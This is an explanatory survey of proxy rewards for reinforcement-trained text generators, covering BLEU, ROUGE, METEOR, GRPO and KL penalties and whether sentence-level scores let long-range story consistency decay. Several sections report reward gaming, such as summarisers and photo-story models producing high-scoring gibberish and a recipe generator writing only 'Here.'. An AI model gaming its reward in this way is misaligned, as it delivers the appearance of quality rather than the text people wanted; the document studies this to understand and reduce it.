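# Proxy rewards in reinforcement-trained text generation: how sentence-level scores can reward fluency while long-range consistency decays

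## How text generators are trained on a score

A text generator writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to imitate human-written text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the generator writes something, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Having people grade every output would be slow and expensive, so developers usually use a proxy reward, a computable score that stands in for the quality people want.

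Some proxy rewards count the words that an output shares with a human-written text. Others come from a learned scorer (or reward model), a model trained on human texts, ratings or preferences to output a quality score. Most of these scores depend on spans of a few words or one sentence. Local quality means grammar, fluency and style as a reader judges them within a sentence or between neighbouring sentences. A long text also needs long-range consistency, which is agreement between its distant parts on topic, characters, facts, time and causes. For example, a character who loses an arm in chapter two should still be missing it in chapter nine.

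The common worry that training on such scores improves local quality but harms long-range consistency combines claims that need separate evidence. Reading a score's definition is often enough to show that it does not measure long-range consistency. Showing that training on the score makes consistency worse requires comparing the same generator before and after training. Some of the earliest experiments also count against the assumption that such training ensures fluency.

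### Predicting the next word

The ordinary method is maximum-likelihood training. The model receives a human-written text up to some point and has to give a high probability to the word that actually comes next. For a text of words w₁ to w_T, training minimises

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The per-word losses sum to the negative log-probability of the whole text, so formally the objective covers the whole text. But during training, the model only predicts the next word after a human-written beginning. When it generates text, it has to continue its own words, including any mistakes. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Because the model was trained only on human text, an early mistake puts it in a context unlike any in its training, and errors accumulate.

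One partial remedy is to feed the model some of its own words during training while keeping the human text as the target. But Ranzato and colleagues point out that if the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the procedure trains it to write "walk" a second time.

Training also optimises something different from what researchers measure. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) notes that the likelihood objective does not rank wrong outputs against each other, since they never occur in the training data. The objective therefore does not rank a translation with one odd word above a string of gibberish. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) adds that a document has many valid summaries, but the likelihood loss counts only the one the human happened to write.

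### Rewarding a finished output

Reinforcement learning treats text generation as a series of choices. At each step, the text generator, called the policy, chooses the next token based on the input and the tokens so far. The finished text receives a reward r, and training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to maximise the average reward of the texts it produces.

The difficulty is that nobody can differentiate a word count. A small change in θ changes probabilities smoothly, but the number of matching words in a given text either stays the same or jumps. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round this because it needs only the value of the reward, not its derivative. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, state its gradient for a loss L equal to the negative expected reward:

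∇L(θ) = −E[(r(w) − b) ∇ log p(w)]

Here w is a text sampled from the model, p(w) is its probability under the model, and b is the baseline, a reference value. In practice the programmer samples a text, scores it and subtracts the baseline from the score. The update makes the text more probable if the difference is positive and less probable if it is negative. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate, which is severe when each update uses a single sample. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as b does not depend on the sampled text. The baseline's contribution is then b times the sum of ∇p(w) over all possible texts, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

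Since log p(w) is a sum over tokens, the same factor (r − b) multiplies every token's term. Suppose the baseline is 0.30 and a sampled story scores 0.35, although its last sentence contradicts its first. The update then makes the whole story more probable, including the contradiction. Over many samples, the contradiction becomes less probable only if stories containing it tend to score lower, which requires a reward that is sensitive to contradictions. Plain REINFORCE does not address the problem of credit assignment, which is deciding which tokens or sentences to attribute a reward to.

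Several modifications recur in the later literature.

In self-critical training, Rennie and colleagues use the reward for the text the current model writes when it always picks the most probable word as the baseline. A sampled text gains probability only if its reward is higher than that baseline. They also tried a separate baseline for each word, which should have helped with credit assignment, but found no significant further gain on captions.

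Mixing the reward with the likelihood loss keeps the policy close to human text. Paulus and colleagues minimise γ times the reinforcement loss plus (1 − γ) times the likelihood loss. γ also has to correct for the difference in magnitude between the two losses, so their value of 0.9984 does not by itself mean that the likelihood loss had almost no effect.

A KL penalty serves a similar purpose without needing human text during the reinforcement stage. It is subtracted from the reward, or in some implementations from the whole training objective, and it grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of its starting model.

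Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to solve mathematical problems. The policy writes several outputs for the same prompt, and each output's reward counts relative to the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Four outputs with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 get the values −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and so do four outputs with rewards 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. Because of the division by the standard deviation, a tiny difference in score can change the policy as much as a large one. This is harmless only if tiny differences in score reflect real differences in quality. If every output in the group shares a defect that does not affect the reward, training does not discourage that defect.

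*DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. The penalty has since become optional. *AgentMath* (2025) drops it "to facilitate exploration", and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. Both papers concern mathematics, and in the latter a rule-based verifier determines the reward. Dropping the penalty may not be safe when the reward is a rough proxy for good prose. *DeepSeekMath* notes that current algorithms depend fully on the reward signal, although no one can guarantee that it is reliable.

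### Scores that count matching words

The first rewards for text were overlap metrics, which count matches between a generated text and one or more human references. The best known is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) built for machine translation. It counts matching n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, for n from 1 to 4.

For each n, BLEU calculates the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. This share, called precision, is easy to inflate by repeating words. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", a candidate consisting of "the" seven times would have a unigram precision of 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count, crediting an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in the reference, so the precision falls to 2/7. An n-gram's position in the sentence does not affect the precision.

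Clipping does not stop a candidate from being too short. The candidate "of the" can have perfect precision for single words and for pairs. Hence a brevity penalty BP, which is 1 if the candidate length c exceeds the reference length h, and e^(1 − h/c) otherwise. For a two-word candidate and a sixteen-word reference it is e^(−7), less than a thousandth. The full score multiplies this penalty by the geometric mean of the four clipped precisions:

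BLEU = BP · exp(¼ (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄))

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets. They add up the clipped matches over all sentences before dividing, and they compute the brevity penalty once for the entire collection so that short sentences aren't penalized individually. They also warn that scores on single sentences will often differ from human judgement. For example, if all the references happen to read "economy of East Asia", a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses heavily on the longer n-grams even though the meaning is the same. Such accidents tend to cancel out over hundreds of sentences.

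A reward, however, has to score each output separately, and the geometric mean makes a sentence's whole score zero if any one precision is zero. When the candidate "the cat sat on the mat" is scored against the reference about the cat above, the precisions for one, two and three words are 5/6, 3/5 and 1/4, but no run of four words matches, so p₄ and the whole score are zero. For this reason Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, wrote that BLEU scores for single sentences "can be meaningless". Google's translation team replaced BLEU in training with a variant they called GLEU. It pools all n-grams of one to four words, computes the shares of the candidate's and the reference's n-grams that match, and takes the smaller share. The cat sentence gets 9/18, or 0.5. Other implementations keep BLEU and use smoothing to avoid zero precisions.

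Three other overlap metrics appear again and again as rewards.

- METEOR, the metric of Banerjee and Lavie, pairs up the words of the candidate and the reference if they are identical, share a stem or are synonyms, and then combines precision and recall with most of the weight on recall. It deducts up to half of the result when the matched words lie scattered instead of in unbroken runs.
- ROUGE-L belongs to the family of summary scores that *ROUGE* (2004) introduced. It measures the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.
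- CIDEr, by Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), compares a one-sentence image description with many human descriptions of the same image. It gives more weight to n-grams that are rare across the whole collection of images, and averages the similarity over the human descriptions.

### What the reward scores, and what gets the credit

A reward function can score a single token, a sentence, a few neighbouring sentences or a whole text. A sentence score can reflect grammar and wording, and a score for neighbouring sentences can also reflect whether one follows from another. A score can reflect an inconsistency between the first page and the last only if the scoring procedure takes both pages as input.

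A score computed over a whole text can still miss long-range inconsistencies. BLEU, for example, counts runs of at most four words, even in a text of a thousand words. Learned scorers can in principle do better, though at least one widely used for translation failed to penalize plain repetition.

The text that a reward scores can also differ from the text that receives the credit. In one variant of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* scores each step of a mathematical solution and credits every token with the normalised rewards of the steps that end at or after it. This worked better than giving the whole solution one score. The steps of a mathematical solution can be checked for correctness, which is rarely true of the paragraphs of a story.

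Many papers call training "sequence-level" when the reward covers the whole output, however short it is. "Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks" (Ranzato et al.) used headlines of about ten words, captions of up to 15 words and translated sentences of up to 25 words in its experiments. A claim that sequence-level training improves the whole sequence may therefore apply to only a single sentence.

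### The first results

Ranzato and colleagues gave the first prominent demonstration of training text generators on a score in 2015. REINFORCE alone failed on their tasks because, with a vocabulary of around ten thousand words, a policy that starts from random choices almost never produces a good sentence. Their method, MIXER, starts from a model already trained with maximum likelihood. It then applies the reward to only the last two or three words of each sentence, with the likelihood loss on the rest, and extends the rewarded part backwards until it covers the whole sentence.

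Scores rose on all three tasks when measured by the same metrics that served as rewards. ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, rose from 13.01 to 16.22 for headlines. BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73 for German–English translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 for image captions. But the headline model trained on ROUGE had a BLEU score of 5.80, below the 8.16 of the model with ordinary training. Ranzato and colleagues concluded that one should optimise the metric used at test time. The result could equally mean that at least one of the two metrics was a poor guide to headline quality.

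Rennie and colleagues made a fuller comparison using image captions. They trained the same type of model on each of four metrics and evaluated every version on all four.

| Trained on | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 28.6 | 90.9 | 24.1 | 52.3 |
| BLEU | 33.2 | 94.4 | 24.6 | 53.9 |
| CIDEr | 31.9 | 106.3 | 25.5 | 54.3 |
| METEOR | 25.3 | 80.5 | 25.9 | 51.3 |
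| ROUGE-L | 31.6 | 97.7 | 24.5 | 55.4 |

Each metric was highest for the model trained on it. Training on CIDEr, BLEU or ROUGE-L also raised the other scores, so in this setting a gain on one of them was not purely an artefact of that metric. Training on METEOR, however, raised METEOR by 1.8 points but lowered CIDEr by more than ten, an early sign of a weakness that story generators later exploited much further.

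None of these numbers comes from human readers, but Google's translation team did ask human raters. The team trained models by maximum likelihood to convergence, then refined them with GLEU as the reward. It used the mean reward of 15 sampled translations as the baseline and mixed in a small share of the likelihood loss. For English–French, the average BLEU score of a single model rose from 38.95 to 39.92. For English–German, it rose by about 0.4 on the development data but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test set.

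Raters scored English–French translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. The translations came from combinations of eight models, for which refinement with reinforcement learning had raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16. The average human score went from 4.46 to 4.44, which is not evidence of either harm or improvement. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* offers several possible reasons: the sample was small, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too slight for people to notice, and BLEU may not match quality as raters perceive it. Because the team found the result doubtful, it left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on Google's much larger production data.

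Paulus and colleagues found that training on a score can make the text worse. They trained a model to summarise CNN and Daily Mail news articles in a few sentences, first by maximum likelihood and then with ROUGE-L as the reward, either alone or mixed with the likelihood loss. For 100 articles, five raters each graded the summaries from 1 to 10 on readability and on relevance, meaning how well a summary captured the important parts of the article.

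| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

In experiments by Paulus and colleagues, the model with the highest ROUGE scores wrote by far the least readable summaries. This is reward gaming, in which the policy gets a high proxy reward with text that is poor by the standard the reward stands for. The model's summary of a Formula One report opens with two good sentences, then breaks down into "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It still had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, against 41.58 for the likelihood-trained model's summary of the same article, because the fragments contain matching words and ROUGE does not penalize broken grammar. When ROUGE-2 was the reward instead, the summaries nearly always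 ran to the maximum length and often stopped in mid-sentence.

So training on an overlap metric alone does not guarantee fluency, even within a sentence. In this experiment, fluency returned when training also included the likelihood loss. The mixed model's summary of the same race report is readable, but it wrongly describes the driver Jenson Button, who never started the race, as someone's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". The likelihood-trained model also made up a fact about Button, so a single example cannot show that the reward was to blame. It does show that fixing the grammar does not necessarily fix the facts. The low rate of repetition was not entirely due to the reward either, because a fixed rule prevented all the models from writing the same three words in a row twice.

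A paper by other researchers, *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), omits the model trained on ROUGE alone from its score comparison, citing the model's poor readability. Mixed objectives and KL penalties became common safeguards.

BLEU has nonetheless stayed in use as a reward. *TensorBLEU* (Filipek, October 2025) presents software that computes it on graphics processors during training, up to 40 times faster than NLTK, a standard language-processing library. Filipek argues that one score for a whole batch of texts is too weak a training signal, so each text needs its own. He calls this "per-sentence" BLEU, although the test sequences are 256 or 1,024 tokens long, so a "sentence" here can be several paragraphs. The experiments measure speed and check that the scores agree with NLTK's, but they do not test how training a policy on matches of four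 tokens or fewer affects a 1,024-token text.

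## A worked example: why scoring sentences one by one misses contradictions

The following story has 40 tokens if every word and every full stop counts as one.

> One cold winter Mara sold her boat. By spring Mara missed the open sea. All summer Mara worked in a bakery. In autumn Mara bought the boat back. That same day Mara sailed it south.

Each of the five sentences has eight tokens and names Mara once. The sentences depend on each other, since Mara can buy the boat back only because she sold it and can sail it south only once she has it again.

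### Scoring each sentence alone

Suppose a scorer reads one sentence s at a time and gives it a number f(s) for grammar and style. The reward for the story is the sum:

R = f(s₁) + f(s₂) + f(s₃) + f(s₄) + f(s₅)

Reversing the order of the sentences leaves R unchanged, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. But the story now opens with "That same day Mara sailed it south", before any day or boat has been mentioned, and ends with the sale.

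The next edit restores the order and changes "sold" to "burned". The first sentence is still fluent, so the change shouldn't lower its score for grammar and style, and if f(s₁) stays the same, so does R. But Mara now buys back a boat that burned months earlier. Changing "Mara" to "Nora" in the fourth sentence also creates an error that sentence-level scoring can miss, because "In autumn Nora bought the boat back" is wrong only in the context of the other four sentences.

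Taking the average, product or minimum of the five scores would not help, since each depends only on the same five numbers. A sum can reflect a contradiction if its terms depend on context. The log-probability that a language model gives a text is a sum, but each term depends on all the preceding text, so it could in principle fall sharply at the word "Nora". A scorer that took neighbouring sentences in pairs might detect the reversed order. It would still not detect the contradiction about the burned boat, because someone who burned her boat in winter may well miss the sea in spring, and every other neighbouring pair fits together too. To detect it, a scorer needs the first and fourth sentences together.

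Even a scorer that receives the whole text may depend on only part of it. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), He, Zhang and colleagues damaged Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens by replacing ten consecutive tokens with random ones. They then applied MAUVE, a metric that compares a set of texts with human-written ones using a language model's internal representations. With GPT-2 as the language model, damage at the end of the paragraphs cut the score by 99.4%, but damage at the start cut it by only 1.3%. With RoBERTa instead, the score fell by about 90% or more wherever the damage was. MAUVE takes its representation from the last token, and GPT-2 mostly attends to nearby tokens. *OpenMEVA* (2021), a benchmark for story metrics, likewise found that existing metrics "fail to recognize discourse-level incoherence".

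### BLEU over the whole story

Now we compute BLEU over all 40 tokens at once, with the original story as the only reference. The story contains 40 single tokens, 39 adjacent pairs, 38 runs of three and 37 runs of four. All the variants below are the same length as the original, so there is no brevity penalty.

Writing "Nora" once, in the fourth sentence, spoils one single token, two pairs, three runs of three and four runs of four. The score is

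BLEU = (39/40 · 37/39 · 35/38 · 33/37)^¼ ≈ 0.93

Writing "she" there instead spoils exactly the same runs and also gives 0.93, although it does the story no harm.

If the heroine is instead called Nora all five times, the story is as good as the original but has five times as many mismatches, because the names are too far apart for any run of four tokens to contain two of them.

| Version | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | BLEU |
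|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40/40 | 39/39 | 38/38 | 37/37 | 1.00 |
| "she" for the fourth "Mara" | 39/40 | 37/39 | 35/38 | 33/37 | 0.93 |
| "Nora" for the fourth "Mara" | 39/40 | 37/39 | 35/38 | 33/37 | 0.93 |
| "burned" for "sold" | 39/40 | 37/39 | 35/38 | 33/37 | 0.93 |
| Sentences in reverse order | 40/40 | 38/39 | 33/38 | 28/37 | 0.89 |
| "Nora" for every "Mara" | 35/40 | 29/39 | 23/38 | 17/37 | 0.65 |

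All three damaged stories score well above the consistent story about Nora. BLEU penalizes departures from the reference's wording, and a writer who changes a name and uses the new one throughout has to depart from that wording five times.

The order of the matching pieces hardly affects the score either. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, pointed out that one can cut a text wherever a pair of adjacent words fails to match the reference and shuffle the pieces without losing a match. A text of k tokens with b matching pairs has k − b pieces, which can be arranged in (k − b)! orders. One real translation of 18 tokens had 40,320 orders. The story about Nora has 40 − 29 = 11 pieces, five of which are the word "Nora", so 11!/5! = 332,640 different texts score at least 0.65, including one that begins "Nora Nora Nora Nora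 Nora sailed it south."

Callison-Burch and colleagues also give a case from a 2005 evaluation of translation systems. Two translations of a sentence about an Iranian minister had similar numbers of matches with the reference translation, but the judges gave one 5 and 4 out of 5 for preserving the meaning and the other 3 and 2. The one they rated higher said the minister "will not attend" a conference where the reference had "would boycott", and a paraphrase like this doesn't count as a match.

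### A blind reward is not the same as poor credit assignment

A reward is blind to a defect if its value is the same whether or not the defect is present. Credit assignment is a separate problem, and improving it does not make the reward depend on the defect.

A program could read the whole story and deduct a point if the boat burns and Mara later buys it back. Under plain REINFORCE, the deduction applies to all 40 tokens, but contradictory stories still score lower, so over many samples training makes "burned" less probable in this context. Better credit assignment would only speed this up.

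When the reward is the sum of sentence scores, drawing more samples doesn't help. Passing later rewards back to earlier tokens, as *DeepSeekMath* does with the steps of a solution, would give the word "burned" f(s₁) + … + f(s₅). If the other sentences are the same, "sold" would receive the same total, since no later score depends on what happened to the boat. In practice the first sentence also influences which sentences the policy writes next, so the credit can reflect which openings tend to lead to fluent sentences, but not whether those sentences agree with the opening.

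Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018) address both problems in *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*. They object that n-gram metrics give only a "myopic" view of a text, and that giving every sentence the same overall reward can penalise good sentences for faults in others. Their method credits each word with its sentence's reward, which can carry information about coherence because it depends on the order of the surrounding sentences. The same credit rule applied to f(s) would leave the burned boat undetected.

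### Three routes from blindness to decay

When the reward can't detect contradictions, they become more common only if something else pushes the policy toward them or at least fails to keep it from drifting.

The simplest possible explanation is that the reward does not depend on whether Mara keeps her name. Training changes the policy's parameters to raise the reward, and the same parameters affect the name. If a change happens to make the name less consistent, nothing corrects it. A control experiment in *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can change without any useful signal. Two language models were trained with GRPO on random rewards between 0 and 1. The 3-billion-parameter model's average score on four instruction-following benchmarks fell from 30.1 to 25.8, while the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 34.3 to 35.3. Random rewards favour no direction on average,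 but each update uses only a few samples, and GRPO's normalisation treats chance differences between them as real.

After training with BLEU as the reward, the smaller model opened 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", a word found in fewer than 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a slight tendency already present in the model. Neither result concerns long-range consistency, but they show that a model's habits can change a lot even when the reward doesn't favor the change. Such drift could also make a story more consistent, but a model that is already mostly consistent has more room to get worse than to improve.

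Displacement happens only if text that scores higher on the rewarded features has to be worse on the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this trade-off in a mathematical model. A person values several attributes of the world, but the proxy covers only some of them. More of every attribute is better, but limited resources rule out having the maximum of all of them. They prove that if optimisation of the proxy settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, one could give up a little of a missing attribute, use the freed resources on a rewarded one and raise the proxy further, so the state would not be final.

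In this example, a story has two attributes, fluency F and consistency K, neither of which can be negative, and its total value is F + K. F² + K² cannot exceed 100, a limit of the same form as one Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use in an example about content recommendation. A model starts at F = 2 and K = 7, for a total of 9, and is rewarded only for F. At first F can rise to about 7.1 without reducing K, which brings the total to 14.1. After that, every gain in F reduces K, until F is 10, K is 0 and the total is 10. A short training run would therefore look like a success, and a longer one would undo most of the gain.

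Whether real stories face such a limit is an empirical question. In a story of fixed length, a sentence that reminds the reader who owns the boat takes up space that a more polished sentence could fill. But keeping Mara's name the same takes no extra words, so the theorem may matter little for that kind of consistency.

Exploitation means gaming the reward, as in the garbled summary of the Formula One race. If the reward is the sum of sentence scores, the best-scoring five-sentence story is the highest-scoring sentence written five times. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that a policy that maximises only expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Even with a perfect reward, the policy would write the same excellent story every time. Loss of variety is therefore a separate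 problem from loss of consistency, though both occur when the top-scoring text is repetitive or incoherent.

Nonsense can score better than real text under a language model. Tianxing He and colleagues made 256-token texts by randomly stringing together the ten most frequent four-token sequences in a collection of Wikipedia articles. They scored these texts by perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict (lower is better). Under GPT-2, real paragraphs had an average perplexity of 25.6, while the random texts averaged 4.5. Random texts made from the hundred most frequent sequences scored 18.2, still better than the real paragraphs. On a similar measure using RoBERTa, random texts scored better than real ones when made from the top ten or fifty sequences, but not the top hundred.

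A policy can find such loopholes in training. Given a title and ingredient list for chili grits, one of Bosselut and colleagues' recipe generators wrote only the word "Here." They fixed this by mixing in the likelihood loss. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026), which uses a reward that averages scores over tokens, instead adds the human reference to each GRPO group. The reference raises the group's mean reward, so trivial outputs with lower rewards fall further below it. This discourages empty text, but it penalizes the contradiction about the burned boat only if the token scores already do.

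BLEU's clipping makes repetition less profitable, but the 332,640 shuffled stories show that it does not enforce a sensible order.

### Why consistency may survive

The policy does not start from nothing. A language model trained on human text already tends to keep names and facts the same, and a KL penalty makes it costly to abandon the starting model's habits. Korbak and colleagues give the policy that is best when the objective is the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀:

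π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For two stories x and y, it cancels:

π*(x) / π*(y) = π₀(x) / π₀(y) · exp((r(x) − r(y))/β)

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose the starting model writes the version with the sold boat 99 times as often as the version with the burned boat. The sum of sentence scores gives both versions the same reward, so the best policy also writes them at 99 to 1, and in this case the reward doesn't make the contradiction more common even though it can't detect it at all.

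The protection weakens as soon as the inconsistent story scores higher. Under BLEU, the story with one stray "Nora" scores 0.28 higher than the story that is about Nora throughout. With β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds in favour of the inconsistent story by exp(2.8), or about 16.

The KL penalty also doesn't prevent a policy from specialising in bad stories that the starting model occasionally wrote. Suppose 5% of the starting model's stories contain a contradiction, and the new policy writes only those, in the same relative proportions. Its KL divergence from the starting model is then log 20, or about 3, which gives a penalty of 0.3 at β = 0.1. Training would still favour this policy if it raised average reward by more than 0.3. *ARMOR* (2026) makes the general point for models trained to reason that the penalty applies to outputs that were improbable under the starting model, not to the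 loss of good outputs that used to be common. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure to collapse comes from maximising expected reward itself, and the KL penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning.

Reinforcement learning seems to limit forgetting even without an explicit penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with a reward that recorded only success or failure. As the model improved at the new task, its results on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Ordinary training on example answers reached similar accuracy but caused much more forgetting. They argue that reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of texts the model already writes, so it tends to find a solution close to the starting model.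 The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting fairly well.

That is a serious reason to doubt that decay is inevitable. But the benchmarks covered subjects such as general knowledge, common sense and programming, and none tested whether a long text stays consistent. Also, a success-or-failure reward stops changing the model once nearly all the answers are right, whereas a BLEU score for an open-ended story almost never gets near 1, so some further change would nearly always raise it.

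### The references are consistent too

Defenders of overlap metrics can fairly reply that human references rarely contradict themselves. In the example, the original story scores 1.00 and the story with one wrong name scores 0.93, so a policy that learns to match the reference will also learn to keep the name the same. Training on BLEU would then improve consistency even though BLEU doesn't measure it.

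Results from Chang and colleagues, who used BLEU as the GRPO reward for following general instructions, mostly writing tasks, lend this some support. Their 7-billion-parameter model rose from 34.3 to 44.6 on the four benchmarks, close to the 45.9 it reached with a learned reward model. On a set of creative tasks, the two versions scored 66.7 and 67.2. Two annotators, both co-authors of the paper, compared 120 pairs of outputs and judged the BLEU-trained model's at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. So training on BLEU need not make a modern model's prose much worse. However, the training outputs had at most 512 tokens, and none of these tests measured consistency between distant parts of a long text.

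The reply works best when the prompt leaves little choice about the content, as in translation. If the source text names Mara and says she sold her boat, the story about Nora is wrong and deserves its low score. The policy can find the right name in its input, and each correction brings the output closer to a consistent text. As the number of Noras falls from five to zero, BLEU rises from 0.65 to 0.73, 0.80, 0.87, 0.93 and 1.00.

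Now suppose the prompt asks only for a story about a woman and a boat, without giving the name used in the reference. If the policy writes about Nora throughout, the same scores apply, and changing just one "Nora" to "Mara" raises BLEU even though it makes the story inconsistent. All four mixtures of the names score higher than the consistent original.

BLEU is usually computed against several references to allow for variety. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, explains that this is because a text has many correct translations, none of which is the single standard. Suppose the Mara story and the Nora story both serve as references. Each now scores 1.00, as it should. But a story that calls its heroine Mara three times and Nora twice also scores 1.00, because every run of up to four tokens occurs in one reference or the other.

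Using one of the two references at random for each update does not solve the problem. A story with a single name throughout scores 1.00 half the time and 0.65 the other half, an average of 0.826. The story with three Maras and two Noras scores 0.87 or 0.80, an average of 0.832 (both averages use unrounded scores). The inconsistent story therefore scores slightly higher on average, although both references are perfectly consistent. Real alternative stories differ in far more than a name, and a good starting model would seldom produce such a mixture. But when a prompt has many good answers, the text with the highest expected score may be inconsistent even if every reference is consistent.

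## Photo-album stories trained on METEOR, ROUGE, BLEU and CIDEr

In an early test of these mechanisms on real stories, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *No Metrics Are Perfect*, took a model that writes stories from photo albums and trained it further on each of four overlap metrics. Two of the metrics produced gibberish and the other two changed little. They then trained a scorer on human stories and used it as the reward. Human raters preferred the resulting stories, even though this reward also scored one sentence at a time.

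### Five photos, five sentences

In visual storytelling, a program receives five photos in order and writes a short story about them, usually one sentence per photo. Huang, Ferraro and colleagues built the standard data set, VIST, from 10,117 Flickr albums of events such as birthdays and graduations (*Visual Storytelling*, 2016). Each album has five human stories, two by crowd workers who chose the photos themselves and three by workers who wrote about a selection already made. VIST was still in use in 2025, for example in *VIST-GPT*.

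The data are poorly suited to studying entity continuity, the part of long-range consistency that requires people, places and objects to keep their names, traits and states. Huang and colleagues replaced people's names with a generic male or female placeholder, so a story that switched from Mara to Nora would look the same as one that didn't. Surikuchi, Fernández and Pezzelle (2024) mention in *Not (yet) the whole story* that images sampled from Flickr albums may also lack consistent characters.

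Huang and colleagues recommended METEOR for measuring progress because, of the three automatic scores they tried, it correlated best with human ratings of 3,000 stories. But the correlation was only 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and BLEU's was 0.08. In one of their experiments, forbidding a generator to use the same content word twice in a story raised its METEOR score by more than two points, but the stories could still be incoherent. One about a family outing to the beach ends, "The boat was a little too much to drink."

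Wang and colleagues' policy first encodes the five photos together, so that its representation of each photo also reflects the others. Five decoders with identical weights then write one sentence each, in parallel. The decoder for the fourth sentence, for example, does not receive the first sentence. It can stay on topic because the photos belong together, but it has no direct way to avoid contradicting or repeating what another decoder writes.

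### One model, four rewards

Wang and colleagues first trained the model with maximum likelihood, using some words it had generated itself as input. They then continued training with a policy gradient, using one metric at a time as the reward.

| Trained on | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 62.3 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| METEOR | 68.1 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
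| ROUGE-L | 58.1 | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
| BLEU | 62.1 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| CIDEr | 61.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |

Training on METEOR produced the largest gain on any metric and did nearly the most damage. One of the resulting stories begins "We had a great time to have a lot of the" and ends in strings such as "The and it were to be the." The first five words are a stock phrase in holiday stories, and nearly every word after them is a function word found in almost any human story. METEOR weights recall most heavily, so a text that contains the reference's common words scores well even after the penalty for scattered matches.

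The other columns fit this explanation. BLEU-1, which counts single words, rose by almost six points, while BLEU-4, which also requires matching runs of up to four words, fell by half. CIDEr, which gives little weight to common words, fell by 86%. When Rennie and colleagues trained a caption generator on METEOR, CIDEr fell by only 11%. The difference is probably because captions of one image resemble each other, whereas people tell quite different stories about the same album, which leaves function words as the safest matches. Wang, Han and Poon (2022), in *RoViST*, found that several metrics agreed less with human ratings of photo stories when they used three reference stories instead of two. They suspected that the extra reference added matches on words like "the" and "and".

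Wang and colleagues' example from the ROUGE-trained model is just "we the was a . and to the ." repeated several times. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so this string can match many English sentences. Suppose the reference were "We loved the party. It was a great day and we went to the beach." Ignoring full stops, all seven words of the nonsense occur in it in the right order, so precision is 7/7 and recall is 7/15. But only two of the string's six word pairs match ("was a" and "to the"), and no run of three does. The model's actual scores also fall as the matching runs get longer, from 58.1 on BLEU-1 to 18.5 on BLEU-2, 1.6 on BLEU-3 and zero on BLEU-4.

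These models do lose overall coherence, as Wang and colleagues say, but they also write ungrammatical sentences. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the idea that a proxy reward at least ensures fluency. It provides little evidence on whether long-range consistency decays while the prose stays good.

### Sensible stories that score zero

Training on BLEU or CIDEr brought little improvement, though it did not produce nonsense. The CIDEr score fell slightly in the model trained to raise it. Wang and colleagues found that a large number of stories, including many that made sense, scored close to zero on both CIDEr and BLEU-3.

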